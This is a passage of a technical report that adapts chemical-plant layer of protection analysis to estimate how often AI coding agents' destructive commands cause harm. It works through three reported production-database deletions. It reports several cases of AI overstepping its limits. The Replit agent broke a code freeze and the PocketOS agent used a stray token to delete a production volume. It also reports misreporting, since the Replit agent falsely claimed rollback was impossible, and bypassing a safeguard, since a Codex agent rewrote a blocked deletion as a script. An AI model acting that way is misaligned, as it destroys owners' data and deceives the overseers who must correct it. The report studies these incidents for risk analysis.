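# Estimating the conditions that turn an AI agent's destructive action into harm

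## What turns an agent's destructive action into harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a request, such as a shell command or a database query, and the software around the model runs it and returns the output. People use agents to write and test code, clear out storage and change the settings of cloud servers, all of which can involve deleting things.

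Some agents need approval before they act. In manual mode, a permission prompt shows a person the pending action and holds it until they accept or refuse it. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier replaces the person and allows or blocks actions. In bypass mode, actions run without any check.

The harm a deletion causes depends partly on whether it happens in production or staging. Production is the live systems and data that an organisation and its customers depend on. Staging is a copy of those systems where developers test changes before customers see them. Someone may need an afternoon to rebuild a wiped staging database, but the same command run in production can close a business for days.

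An attempted destructive action is a command or tool call by an agent that would delete, overwrite or corrupt something of value if it ran and nothing undid it. An attempt does not always lead to harm. A person may refuse to approve the command, or the agent may lack the password to the live system. Even if a deletion succeeds, an engineer may be able to restore last night's backup. Estimating how often attempts end in harm therefore requires estimating how often all of these safeguards fail together. Chemical engineers have worked on a problem with the same structure for decades.

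### From initiating event to harm in a chemical plant

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way of calculating how often a particular accident will happen. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces it to work inside chemical companies during the 1990s. The institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published the first textbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001. According to the book, engineers and managers had until then argued over how many safeguards a plant needed, and occasionally the loudest or most persistent person won.

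The method analyses one scenario at a time, and the CCPS glossary defines a scenario as one cause paired with one consequence. An analyst starts with the initiating event, which is the breakdown, mistake or outside event that moves the plant from a normal state to an abnormal one, and assigns it a frequency per year. The analyst then gives each protection layer a probability of failing when needed. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the sequence, such as a relief valve or an operator who responds to an alarm. A valve that sticks once in every hundred times it is needed has a failure probability of 0.01. If every layer fails, the loss event occurs, such as a tank overflowing or a vessel bursting. P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue University, draws the loss event in the middle of a diagram, with the measures that prevent it on the left and the measures that limit the damage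 on the right.

Whether an action causes harm also depends on facts about the plant that are neither triggers nor safeguards. An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the sequence to reach a loss event, but that causes nothing by itself. AIChE's glossary entry *Enabling Condition* excludes failures, errors and protection layers, and requires the condition to be expressed as a probability without units. Typical examples in AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* are a unit that happens to be running in recycle mode, a batch that uses a particular raw material, and a very cold day. A conditional modifier is the probability that a loss, once it has occurred, leads to the harm the analyst is counting. In AIChE's summary of the CCPS guidance, enabling conditions belong to the part of the sequence before the release and conditional modifiers to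 the part after it.

The summary gives the example of a small building full of measuring instruments that run on nitrogen, which is not poisonous but can displace the oxygen in a closed room and suffocate anyone inside. Operators enter several times a shift to take readings, and the ventilation serves only to control the temperature. If a nitrogen line breaks, whether the air becomes dangerous depends on the size of the hole and the pressure in the line, so the analyst multiplies the frequency of leaks by the fraction that would create a hazardous atmosphere. That fraction is the first conditional modifier. The second is the probability that someone is in the building at the time, and the third is the probability that the person is seriously harmed. Without these modifiers, the analyst would count every leak as a casualty, even a small one in an empty building.

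The standard definitions come from CCPS's *Guidelines for enabling conditions and conditional modifiers in layer of protection analysis* (2014). According to AIChE's summary, risk analysts used enabling conditions and conditional modifiers for many years before LOPA existed, to account for facts unrelated to equipment failure, and the 2001 textbook already included both in its worked examples.

### The formula

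Multiplied together, the four kinds of factor give the frequency of harm:

harm frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling-condition probabilities × failure probabilities of protection layers × conditional modifiers

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) explain in *Cyber LOPA* why the expected number of harms per year is the product of λ, the expected number of initiating events per year, and p, the probability that each event leads to harm. If a year brings k initiating events, the expected number of harms is kp, and averaging over the possible values of k gives λp. This doesn't require the events to arrive in any particular pattern, which is useful for agents because an agent whose first deletion fails may try three more within a minute.

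The formula contains only one frequency, λ. Every other term is a number between 0 and 1 with no units. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, report that analysts frequently multiply two frequencies by mistake, which gives an answer in harms per year squared. For example, if a production password turns up in the agent's workspace five times a year, the formula should use the share of attempted deletions that occur while such a password is there, not the frequency of five times a year.

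The remaining difficulty lies in p. It is a joint probability, the probability that several conditions hold at the same time, and it splits into factors like this:

p = P(E) × P(F | E) × P(M | E and F)

E means that the enabling condition holds when the initiating event occurs, F that the protection layers fail, and M that the loss turns into harm. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is a probability among the cases where everything earlier in the sequence has already happened. This can be very different from the probability across all cases.

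Bridges and colleagues give a small example of how far off an estimate can be when it treats related events as independent. A water pipe in Houston has electric heating to stop it freezing, and the heating loses power once a year. Freezing weather lasts about seven days a year there, a probability of 0.02. If the power loss and the weather are independent, the pipe freezes 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. But if the cold causes the power loss, the weather is freezing whenever the heating fails, so the right factor is 1 and the pipe freezes every year. The weather records accurately give the probability of freezing weather on a random day, but the estimate needs the probability on a day when the heating fails. A similar error can occur in estimating what follows the loss event. Workers may spend only a few minutes of each shift in a hazardous area, but where they respond to an alarm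 by going to look, Bridges and colleagues set the probability that someone is present at 1.

### The same terms applied to agents

AI researchers have borrowed risk assessment methods from older industries before. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and selected ten for companies that aim to build human-level AI. The ten include bow tie analysis, which uses the same kind of diagram as P2SAC's, but not LOPA. Koessler and Schuett were concerned with society-wide catastrophes. Data deletion is a smaller and more frequent kind of accident, so it better suits a method that depends on counting.

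For an agent, the initiating event is the attempted destructive action. The protection layers are anything that can stop the command before it takes effect, such as a person at a permission prompt or a classifier. The most important enabling condition in this report is a reachable production credential, meaning a valid password, key or token that the agent can read or use from where it runs, even if nobody intended it to. Such a credential may sit in a settings file for months without doing damage until the agent attempts a deletion that requires it.

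The loss event is the moment the primary copy of the data is gone, before any recovery. The outcome then depends on whether there is a usable copy, meaning one that exists, that the agent cannot delete, and that will restore successfully. The probability that no such copy survives is a conditional modifier. A process engineer might call a backup a safeguard instead, and P2SAC uses the term "mitigative barrier" for measures that act after the loss event. The result is the same under either name, provided the calculation counts the backup only once.

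A hypothetical company runs its agents in bypass mode, and they attempt 20 deletions a year. In 1 of 10 attempts, the agent has access to a production credential and its command reaches live data. Nothing checks the command, so the factor for protection layers is 1. In 1 of 5 of the resulting losses, no usable copy survives.

20 per year × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 harms per year

That is one permanent loss every two and a half years on average. If the losses arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent, not 40 per cent. A company that worries more about outages than about lost records might prefer to stop at the intermediate figure of 2 production losses a year. AIChE's summary allows for this choice, since analysts apply conditional modifiers only when they count final harm, such as deaths at a plant, rather than the loss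 event itself.

Only the 20 in this case describes what the model does, while the other numbers mostly describe the company. The same model, behaving the same way, can therefore do no damage at one company and ruin another, as three more invented deployments show.

| Deployment | Attempts a year | Production credential in reach | Checks fail to stop the command | No usable copy | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
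| Isolated test machine, bypass mode | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Large firm, manual mode, regularly tested backups | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Start-up, bypass mode, live key on every laptop, backups in the same account as the data | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

Each row is a deployment class, a group of agent sessions with settings similar enough that an analyst can treat the conditions as roughly independent. The isolated machine has the same weak backups as the first company and no check on its agent, but one of its factors is zero, so the product is zero. The large firm permanently loses data once in fifty years, even though its reviewers approve half of the bad commands. The model behaves no worse at the start-up, but data loss there is too frequent for any business to survive for long.

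Chemical accidents vary in the same way. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield in England, and the explosions and fire engulfed 20 large storage tanks. The fire burned for five days and the accident cost around £1 billion, but nobody died. Bridges and colleagues note that it happened early on a Sunday morning, and think the same overflow on a normal working day could have killed many people.

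A serious objection to building an estimate on factors like these comes from people who helped to invent LOPA. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the 2001 textbook, and they advised CCPS against publishing the later guidelines. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains why. Companies test their relief valves, but they rarely verify an enabling condition or a conditional modifier, or notice when one changes. That makes both easy to adjust until a plant appears to meet its safety target. The paper reports that, in a review of about 200 scenarios at one large client, the client had misused the probability of people being present roughly 90 per cent of the time. It recommends leaving out most such factors, or including them in the estimate of the accident's severity.

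For agents, that remedy would discard too much. Setting every condition in the table to 1 and keeping only the checks gives 20 harms a year for the isolated machine, 10 for the large firm and 20 for the start-up, which hides nearly all of the difference between them. The complaint about verification is valid, but software is easier to test than the whereabouts of a plant's staff, because an engineer can search an agent's workspace for live keys or try to restore a backup on any working day. Imprecision is the more serious problem. Bridges and colleagues estimate that any factor in such a calculation is usually uncertain by about ten times in either direction, and that the errors tend to go the same way because the same management is responsible for all of the factors. The 500-fold difference between the large firm and the start-up is probably large enough to hold despite that uncertainty,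 but the estimates can't distinguish 0.4 harms a year from 0.2.

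## Finding the conditions in three deleted databases

Leaving a condition out of the formula has the same effect as setting it to 1, as though it always held, so the first step in an estimate is to list the conditions. Past accidents help because they show what had to be true for a deletion to succeed. The people whose data disappeared have given detailed accounts of three accidents, at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. In each, an AI coding agent deleted a production database, and the owner had the data back within about three days.

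### Replit and SaaStr

Replit is a service on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app there. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's rules file also required the agent to get permission before making changes and to show every proposed change first.

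During the freeze, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it ran `npm run db:push`, a type of script that developers use to make a database's structure match their code. The agent did not have to look for a password. SaaStr later explained that the app's preview and live versions shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. The company lost records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

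The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. The Register's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported instead that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may be a loose description of the same rollback.

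Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. Why it did so is less certain. Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it "panicked", but a language model's generated account of its own motives is not reliable evidence of them, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback. Reports also differ on the context of Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze, while The Register places them beside a complaint that the agent had invented 4,000 people to fill a database. The stakes were fairly low. According to heise, Lemkin described the product as a demo app that held real data and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

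### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches free data engineering courses, and manages its course platform with Terraform. Terraform is a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. It lists everything it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists.

Grigorev published a timeline in his newsletter, alexeyondata, titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. On the evening of 26 February, he was moving a second project's website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Anthropic's agent Claude Code in bypass mode. The agent recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new project, but Grigorev added the project to his existing setup to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

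Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file was still on his old computer. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the course platform and started building it again. He expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was already creating them when he stopped it. He told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first.

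While the agent worked on that, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and the production state file replaced the new one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the job. Grigorev had not noticed the swap, thought the proposal was reasonable and let the command run.

The command deleted the database, the network around it and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots with the database, which Grigorev had not known it would do. He paid for a higher level of support, and within an hour or so AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

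Later summaries blur the role of the state file. Fortune (2026) blamed a small setup mistake on the new laptop, and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes the file as stale. In Grigorev's account, the missing file caused the duplicates, but the destruction came after the file had been restored. The command was dangerous because the file correctly listed the production systems.

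### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent came across a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

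To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control the service. The command deleted the production volume, which Crane said took nine seconds.

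The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported.

The reports disagree largely because Crane wrote his long account before the recovery. He believed that the volume's backups were deleted with it, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* repeated this, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,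 says that the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He reports that PocketOS has all its data, but doesn't say which copy Railway used.

The two men also disagree about the token, though neither disputes that it could delete production. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab listed narrower types that already existed, but conceded that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

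### The removal test

An analyst can use a removal test to decide which facts in these stories belong on the list. The analyst imagines the case with one condition absent and everything else unchanged. If the harm would not have occurred, the condition was necessary in that case. Lawyers use much the same test to find the cause of an injury.

Which conditions matter depends on which harm the analyst has in mind. All three owners recovered their data, so they suffered an outage and days of extra work rather than permanent loss. The first four rows of the table concern the loss event, and the last concerns permanent loss.

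| Condition | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to approve the command | True. A prompt might have prevented the loss | True, but the owner agreed to the command anyway. A prompt would probably have changed nothing | Crane mentions no prompt. A refusal would have prevented the loss |
| The agent could reach a production credential | True, and necessary | True, and necessary | True, and necessary |
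| Other work was not separate from production | True, and necessary: one database served both | True, and necessary: one Terraform setup served both projects | Partly true: staging existed, but the token also worked in production. Necessary |
| Nothing blocked or delayed the deletion | Apparently true. A delay would probably have prevented the loss | True. A lock would probably have prevented the loss | True, and necessary: the API deleted at once |
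| No copy survived beyond the agent's reach | False: a rollback restored the data | False: AWS held a hidden snapshot | False: Railway recovered the data |

The approval row is the hardest to fill in. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had already wrongly answered the question he would have faced at a prompt before `terraform destroy`. A prompt an hour earlier, when Terraform was about to create a hundred resources, would probably have stopped the whole sequence, because he recognised that number as a mistake as soon as he saw it. Whether the safeguard passes the test therefore depends on which command it covers. At Replit, the answer depends on whether someone building an app without a developer would have refused a command as ordinary-looking as `npm run db:push`, and careful analysts could reasonably disagree about that.

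Estimating the effect of deletion protection also takes some guesswork. After the accident, Grigorev turned on deletion locks in Terraform and AWS, but he noted that anyone with the right access can remove them by command. He also recounted a post about OpenAI's agent Codex, which was blocked from running one deletion command and wrote a short Python program that did the same thing. A lock would probably have stopped the accident at DataTalks.Club, where nobody was trying to delete production. It would be less likely to stop an agent that treated the lock as an obstacle to finishing its task.

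The credential and separation rows overlap. At PocketOS, a token that worked only in staging would have removed both conditions, so an estimate that multiplied separate probabilities for them would count one fact twice.

The repairs that followed can partly check these judgements, because they show what the people involved thought had been missing. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, and it extended this to deletions made through its API. Grigorev moved the new project into its own Terraform setup, created backups that Terraform does not manage, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

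A real case comes close to the imagined one in the last row. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong production volume with the same `volumeDelete` command. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. Yet Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer. Either no copy of that volume survived, or one did and the support staff did not offer it, which would have left the customer no better off than having no backup. In the PocketOS case, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it is unclear from the accounts whether that explains the different outcome.

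### Instructions failed and outside copies survived

Kaya and colleagues find that in all three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. The cases support both findings, with some qualifications.

The instructions varied in clarity. Lemkin had explicitly ordered a freeze, and the Replit agent broke it. This is the only one of the three cases in which an agent plainly ignored an order that covered what it did. Grigorev told his agent to leave production alone, but then agreed to the command that destroyed it, without knowing what the state file contained. Crane's post about PocketOS quotes one rule against irreversible commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and another against guessing. Neither mentions volumes or production, although a sensible reader would have understood the intention.

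All three cases also became public because something went wrong. When an instruction works, there is no accident to report, so instructions would appear to fail every time in a collection like this even if they worked 99 times in 100. The same problem affects every row of the table. Production credentials were within reach in all three cases, but we can't infer from this how often they are within reach in ordinary sessions. Larger incident catalogues have the same weakness. We can use the cases to identify conditions, but we need other evidence to estimate their probabilities.

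The evidence on recovery is more useful, because it shows how little the owners knew about their own backups. Grigorev expected to restore the 2 am snapshot and found that it had been deleted with the database. Crane believed that his volume backups had been deleted too, and waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover anything. Lemkin had a working rollback but believed for a time that he did not. In each case the service provider held the copy that could restore the data, and the owner had not planned on using it. If someone had asked the owners a week earlier whether a usable copy would survive a deletion, their answers would have been poor evidence, and a test restore would have been much better.

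It may also be too strong to say that the Replit agent "could not reach" the saved versions. The accounts show that its command left them intact but do not establish whether it had the means to delete them, so an analyst who assumed it had none would be relying on luck.

### Comparing the permitted state with the actual state

After a loss, insurers also have to work out what was true at the time. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the CER framework for losses in which the client's own AI system played a part. An investigator first sets out the permitted state, meaning what the organisation intended the system to do and which limits it enforced. The investigator then reconstructs the actual state at the time of the loss, including the instructions, model, tools, credentials and any approvals.

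A reconstruction of the state at PocketOS would record not only that an agent deleted a volume, as a description of events would, but also that a token with authority over the whole account was in a file the agent could read. Conditions are states, so each gap between what the organisation permitted and what was actually possible is a candidate for the list.

Leung and colleagues did not examine DataTalks.Club, but the comparison also applies there. Grigorev permitted the agent to delete a set of duplicates. However, its credentials let it delete everything, its state file listed production, and the database had no deletion lock. Each of those gaps probably passes the removal test.

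CER scores three things from 0 to 3: the control boundary (C), the evidence (E) and the insurance response (R). A rule that exists only in a prompt or a policy earns 0 for control, because the system can still do what the rule forbids. Leung and colleagues give PocketOS and Replit the same scores:

- C0, because no technical limit kept the agent away from production.
- E2, because the available records would probably allow someone to reconstruct most of what happened.
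- R1, because an ordinary insurance policy might pay, depending on its wording.

They call this result "unbounded". Their assessment of PocketOS treats the backups as lost, which conflicts with Railway's account. If Railway is right, the control score would still be 0, because the token alone was enough to delete production, but the loss to insure would shrink from a database to a few days of disruption.

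The scores cannot go into the harm formula because a control score of 0 is a rank, not a probability. The results are also identical for PocketOS and Replit, even though PocketOS's agent had to find a stray token and Replit's had production access from the start, a difference that matters for prevention. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports and have not tested the framework on a large set of insurance claims.

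Their list of records to keep is more useful in practice. It includes prompts, tool calls, credential use, approvals and the state of backups. A company that keeps these records for ordinary sessions as well as accidents can count how often each condition holds, and it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own explanation of an accident.

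## Deciding what to count as a condition

The removal test produces a list of facts that mattered, but an analyst can't simply give each one a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Some items on the list are safeguards, some overlap, and the event rate may already include others. Each factor below 1 lowers the estimate, so counting something twice makes a company look safer than it is.

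### Disabled checks and missing backups

Bypass mode is a state, because someone chose the setting before the agent did anything and nothing has malfunctioned. A classifier's miss rate is the probability that a protection layer fails, meaning the share of destructive commands the classifier lets through while it is on.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a company's attempted deletions happen in bypass mode and the rest in auto mode, where the classifier misses 1 in 10. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.1 gives 0.03, which would be right only if a command needed both bypass mode and a classifier error in order to run. Either is enough, so the share of commands that run is:

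0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The mistaken figure is twelve times too low.

Process engineers disagree about whether a disabled safeguard counts as a condition. Primatech's *Addressing Enablers in LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, treats a disabled alarm as an enabling condition. Bridges and colleagues include bypasses in the safeguard's own failure probability, and data on relief valves show why. Several companies found that the valves themselves failed 0.1 to 2 per cent of the time. They also found that workers had accidentally left a shut-off valve beside the relief valve closed about 1 to 4 per cent of the time, so an analyst who looked only at the relief valve could miss most of the risk.

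The two approaches give nearly the same answer if the safeguard almost never fails when it is on. An analyst shouldn't assume that about a classifier, so the broader failure probability is the safer choice for agents. The easiest way to calculate it is to put bypass and auto sessions in separate deployment classes. The factor for the bypass class is usually 1, but it can be lower because deny rules, which forbid particular tools or commands, still apply in Claude Code's bypass mode, according to Anthropic.

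Backups need the same care. A company may have no backup, the agent may be able to delete it, or it may not restore, and any of these leaves the company without a usable copy. "No backup" and "backup fails" are therefore parts of one factor. If a backup exists in 90 per cent of cases, lies beyond the agent's reach in 80 per cent of those, and restores in 95 per cent of what remains, then:

P(no usable copy) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.32

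Multiplying the three chances of failure (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05) gives 0.001, about 300 times too low.

Calling the backup a recovery layer instead of a conditional modifier doesn't change the arithmetic, but it can affect how much proof people ask for. After the Buncefield fire, specialists from British industry and its safety regulator formed the Process Safety Leadership Group. Its report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), calls for periodic tests of any layer that acts after a spill. By that standard, a backup that nobody has ever restored gets no credit, so its factor stays at 1.

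### What the event rate already includes

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives an example in which workers fill a petrol tank 50 times a year and open the valves to the wrong tank once in every 200 fills. That produces 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years. Each fill takes 24 hours, so the tank is filling for about 14 per cent of the year. The tank can overflow only during that time, but the 50 fills already account for this because workers can make the error only when they are filling. The Leadership Group therefore rules out multiplying by 0.14 as well, which would stretch the interval to 29 years.

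The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose a company counts 2 attempted deletions a year in sessions that had a production credential, and a tenth of all sessions have one. Multiplying 2 by 0.1 would make the estimate ten times too low, because the count already excludes sessions without a credential. The credential factor belongs in the formula only if the count covers sessions both with and without a credential.

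Which conditions remain to be multiplied also depends on the source of the count. A log of deletion commands that ran already excludes those a reviewer or classifier stopped, so the analyst should not multiply by the probability that those checks fail. A count of tickets about lost production data also already accounts for the credential condition, so only the backup factor remains. It helps to note beside each rate which sessions and commands it covers.

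*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general rule. Its risk score for AI agents is a fraction, with anything that makes an attack more likely or more damaging in the numerator and anything that makes it harder or speeds up recovery in the denominator. A backup clearly belongs in the denominator, but a credential is harder to place. Removing a production key from an agent's workspace could count either as less exposure or as a better control, and the analyst has to pick one. Karim and colleagues also require analysts to model overlapping controls jointly, because two checks that miss the same commands should not each lower the score by the full amount.

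### Faults that wait

Some conditions hold only part of the time, and process engineers call the factor for this "time at risk". AIChE's summary of the CCPS guidance allows this factor only if faults become apparent almost immediately, or if the company reliably finds and corrects hidden faults before the risky period begins.

The Leadership Group explains the reason with a fuel gauge. If the gauge breaks unnoticed while a tank is idle, it will still be broken when the next fill starts, so it can cause an overflow just as a gauge that breaks during a fill can. The analyst may multiply the gauge's failure rate by the fraction of the year spent filling only if someone checks the gauge before each fill.

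A deletion command that an agent runs directly usually passes this test. Without a valid credential the command fails at once, so a credential that appears later makes no difference. But agents also write code that runs later, such as a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, perhaps by removing a column. An agent with no production access might write a migration on Tuesday that removes the wrong column. On Thursday the company's deployment system, which has its own production credentials, could run the migration and destroy the data.

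Suppose the agent writes 4 such migrations a year, the company deploys all of them, and the agent has production access on 1 working day in 10.

| Method | Calculation | Production losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the agent's days with access (wrong) | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No check before deployment | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| A rehearsal that catches three faults in four | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

The agent's access on Tuesday is irrelevant. The analyst should treat the faulty migration as a separate scenario, in which the credential belongs to the deployment system and the rehearsal is a protection layer.

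Bridges and colleagues suggest asking whether someone would discover the fault before the process next enters its risky phase. They found that one large client had misused time at risk essentially every time it appeared, but they accept the factor at plants that first run a dummy batch to check the cooling and controls before the dangerous reaction begins. The closest equivalent for a migration is to run it on a recent copy of production and compare the data before and after. An empty test database wouldn't reveal the problem, because the removed column would have no data to lose.

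Scheduled clean-up jobs and rules that delete old files need the same treatment. Even a valid time-at-risk factor gives only a yearly average, which can hide a short period of very high risk, called peak risk by CCPS.

### When to leave a factor out

AIChE lists several situations in which analysts should leave a factor out, and so treat it as 1. Four of these situations matter most for agents.

There may be too little data to support a number, as when the only evidence comes from published accidents.

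A company's risk limit may already account for a condition. For example, a company might accept one deleted production database every two years because it trusts its backups. It should compare that limit with the rate of deletions, since multiplying the rate by the chance that the backups fail would count the backups twice.

The company may be unable to keep its risk estimate valid. The Leadership Group warns that enabling conditions tend to be features of everyday operation, which people change without realising that a risk estimate depends on them. At a fuel depot, the number of deliveries might rise. At a software company, a developer might paste a production token into a settings file as a quick fix.

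Finally, some companies ignore any factor that changes the result less than tenfold. Similarly, Primatech says analysts usually count a condition only if it holds 10 per cent of the time or less. This saves effort, and a factor of 0.5 matters little when the other numbers could be off tenfold. But applying the threshold to each condition separately can exclude conditions that have a large combined effect. Three independent conditions that each hold 30 per cent of the time together reduce the estimate 37-fold, though none would qualify alone. Primatech allows analysts to count such a group, but warns that its members may depend on one another.

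### The argument over setting unknown conditions to 1

The main argument for always using 1 is that analysts can adjust these factors to reach a target. Bridges and colleagues raise this objection, and their experience with about 200 clients suggests that strict limits encourage the practice. Companies that accepted a fatal accident once in 1,000 years for a given scenario used no such factors, while companies with a limit a hundred times stricter used them heavily. A software team that wants permission to run its agents in bypass mode has a similar motive to find reassuring numbers.

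Supporters of the factors reply that exaggerated estimates also do damage. AIChE warns that such estimates can lead a company to spend its safety budget in the wrong places, and that the exaggeration grows when a scenario has several modifiers. In *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, a conference paper from Eastman Chemical, Chastain calls the factors some of the most contentious in LOPA but says they allow more accurate modelling. Even Bridges and colleagues concede that industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it didn't need.

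Setting the credential factor to 1, which assumes that agents always have a production credential, is cautious for each group of agents separately but can reverse the comparison between groups. Suppose a company has one group that attempts 100 deletions a year and has a production credential in 1 per cent of those attempts, and a second that attempts 20 and has a credential in half of them. With both factors set to 1, the first group appears five times as dangerous, and the company would spend its money there. With the real values, the first group reaches production once a year and the second ten times.

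The sensible compromise is to give a condition that nobody has measured a probability of 1 as a placeholder, then try a plausible lower value. The condition is worth measuring now only if the lower value would change the company's decision. The Leadership Group recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis, and it also set an unknown probability to 1 in its own guidance. At the time, nobody fully understood why the petrol vapour at Buncefield had exploded instead of just burning, so the group tentatively assumed that ignition in calm, stable weather would always cause an explosion. It added that the true probability might be much lower, possibly zero.

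### Whether anyone can audit a condition

Another reason for caution, according to AIChE, is that companies generally can't audit or test conditional modifiers. Software is easier to check than a plant, but a script can check some conditions more completely than others.

| Condition | What a script can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in bypass mode | The setting in force in each session | Other agent tools with their own settings |
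| A production credential is within reach | Whether keys in the workspace work, and what they permit | Keys the agent could fetch from another system |
| The database has no deletion lock | Whether the lock is on | Whether the agent could turn it off |
| No usable copy survives | Whether the latest test restore succeeded | Hidden copies that only the provider can see |
| A reviewer approves a bad command | How long the reviewer took | Whether the reviewer understood the command |

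Organizations can enforce some conditions instead of estimating them. For example, Anthropic lets administrators disable bypass mode in Claude Code through a setting, so a company that enforces this setting no longer has to estimate how often its developers use bypass mode there.

AIChE's worry therefore applies fully to the reviewer and only partly to the other rows. This also narrows the disagreement with Bridges and colleagues, who use a few selected factors when someone can validate them in the field. Even when a script succeeds, its result may be out of date, because it may run at midnight while the formula requires the state at the moment of an attempted deletion. The script should run when a session starts and again whenever the agent tries to delete something.

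### A procedure for each candidate

An analyst can take each item on the list through these steps:

1. Check how the company counted its attempted deletions. If it counted only cases in which the condition held, leave the condition out.
2. Decide whether the item is a safeguard. If so, include the time it spends switched off in its failure probability.
3. Look for other items that describe the same fact, or different ways for the same safeguard to fail, and combine them into one factor.
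4. Ask whether a fault could lie hidden until the condition becomes true. If it could, and nobody reliably checks beforehand, set the time-at-risk factor to 1.
5. Compare the condition with the company's risk limit. If the limit already allows for it, leave it out.
6. Use a value below 1 only if there is a measurement behind it and someone will notice when it changes. Otherwise use 1, and record that it is a placeholder.

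## Choosing the unit of measurement and the data

For each condition that passes those steps, the analyst needs to estimate how often it holds at the moment of the initiating event, as with the freezing pipe in Houston. Here the initiating event is an attempted destructive action. Most published figures measure something else, such as the share of users who have ever switched on bypass mode or the share of sessions that begin in it. These can be far from the figure the analyst needs, because deletions aren't spread evenly over users, sessions or hours. For example, a developer may load a production password only on the afternoons when they change live systems, which is also when the agent has something important to delete.

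### Sessions, actions and attempts

Suppose a company logs 100 agent sessions in a week. Its developers run 75 of them in manual mode, with 20 actions in each. They run the other 25 in bypass mode and let the agent work longer, so each contains 200 actions.

| Mode | Sessions | Actions in each | Total actions | Share of sessions | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75 | 20 | 1,500 | 75% | 23% |
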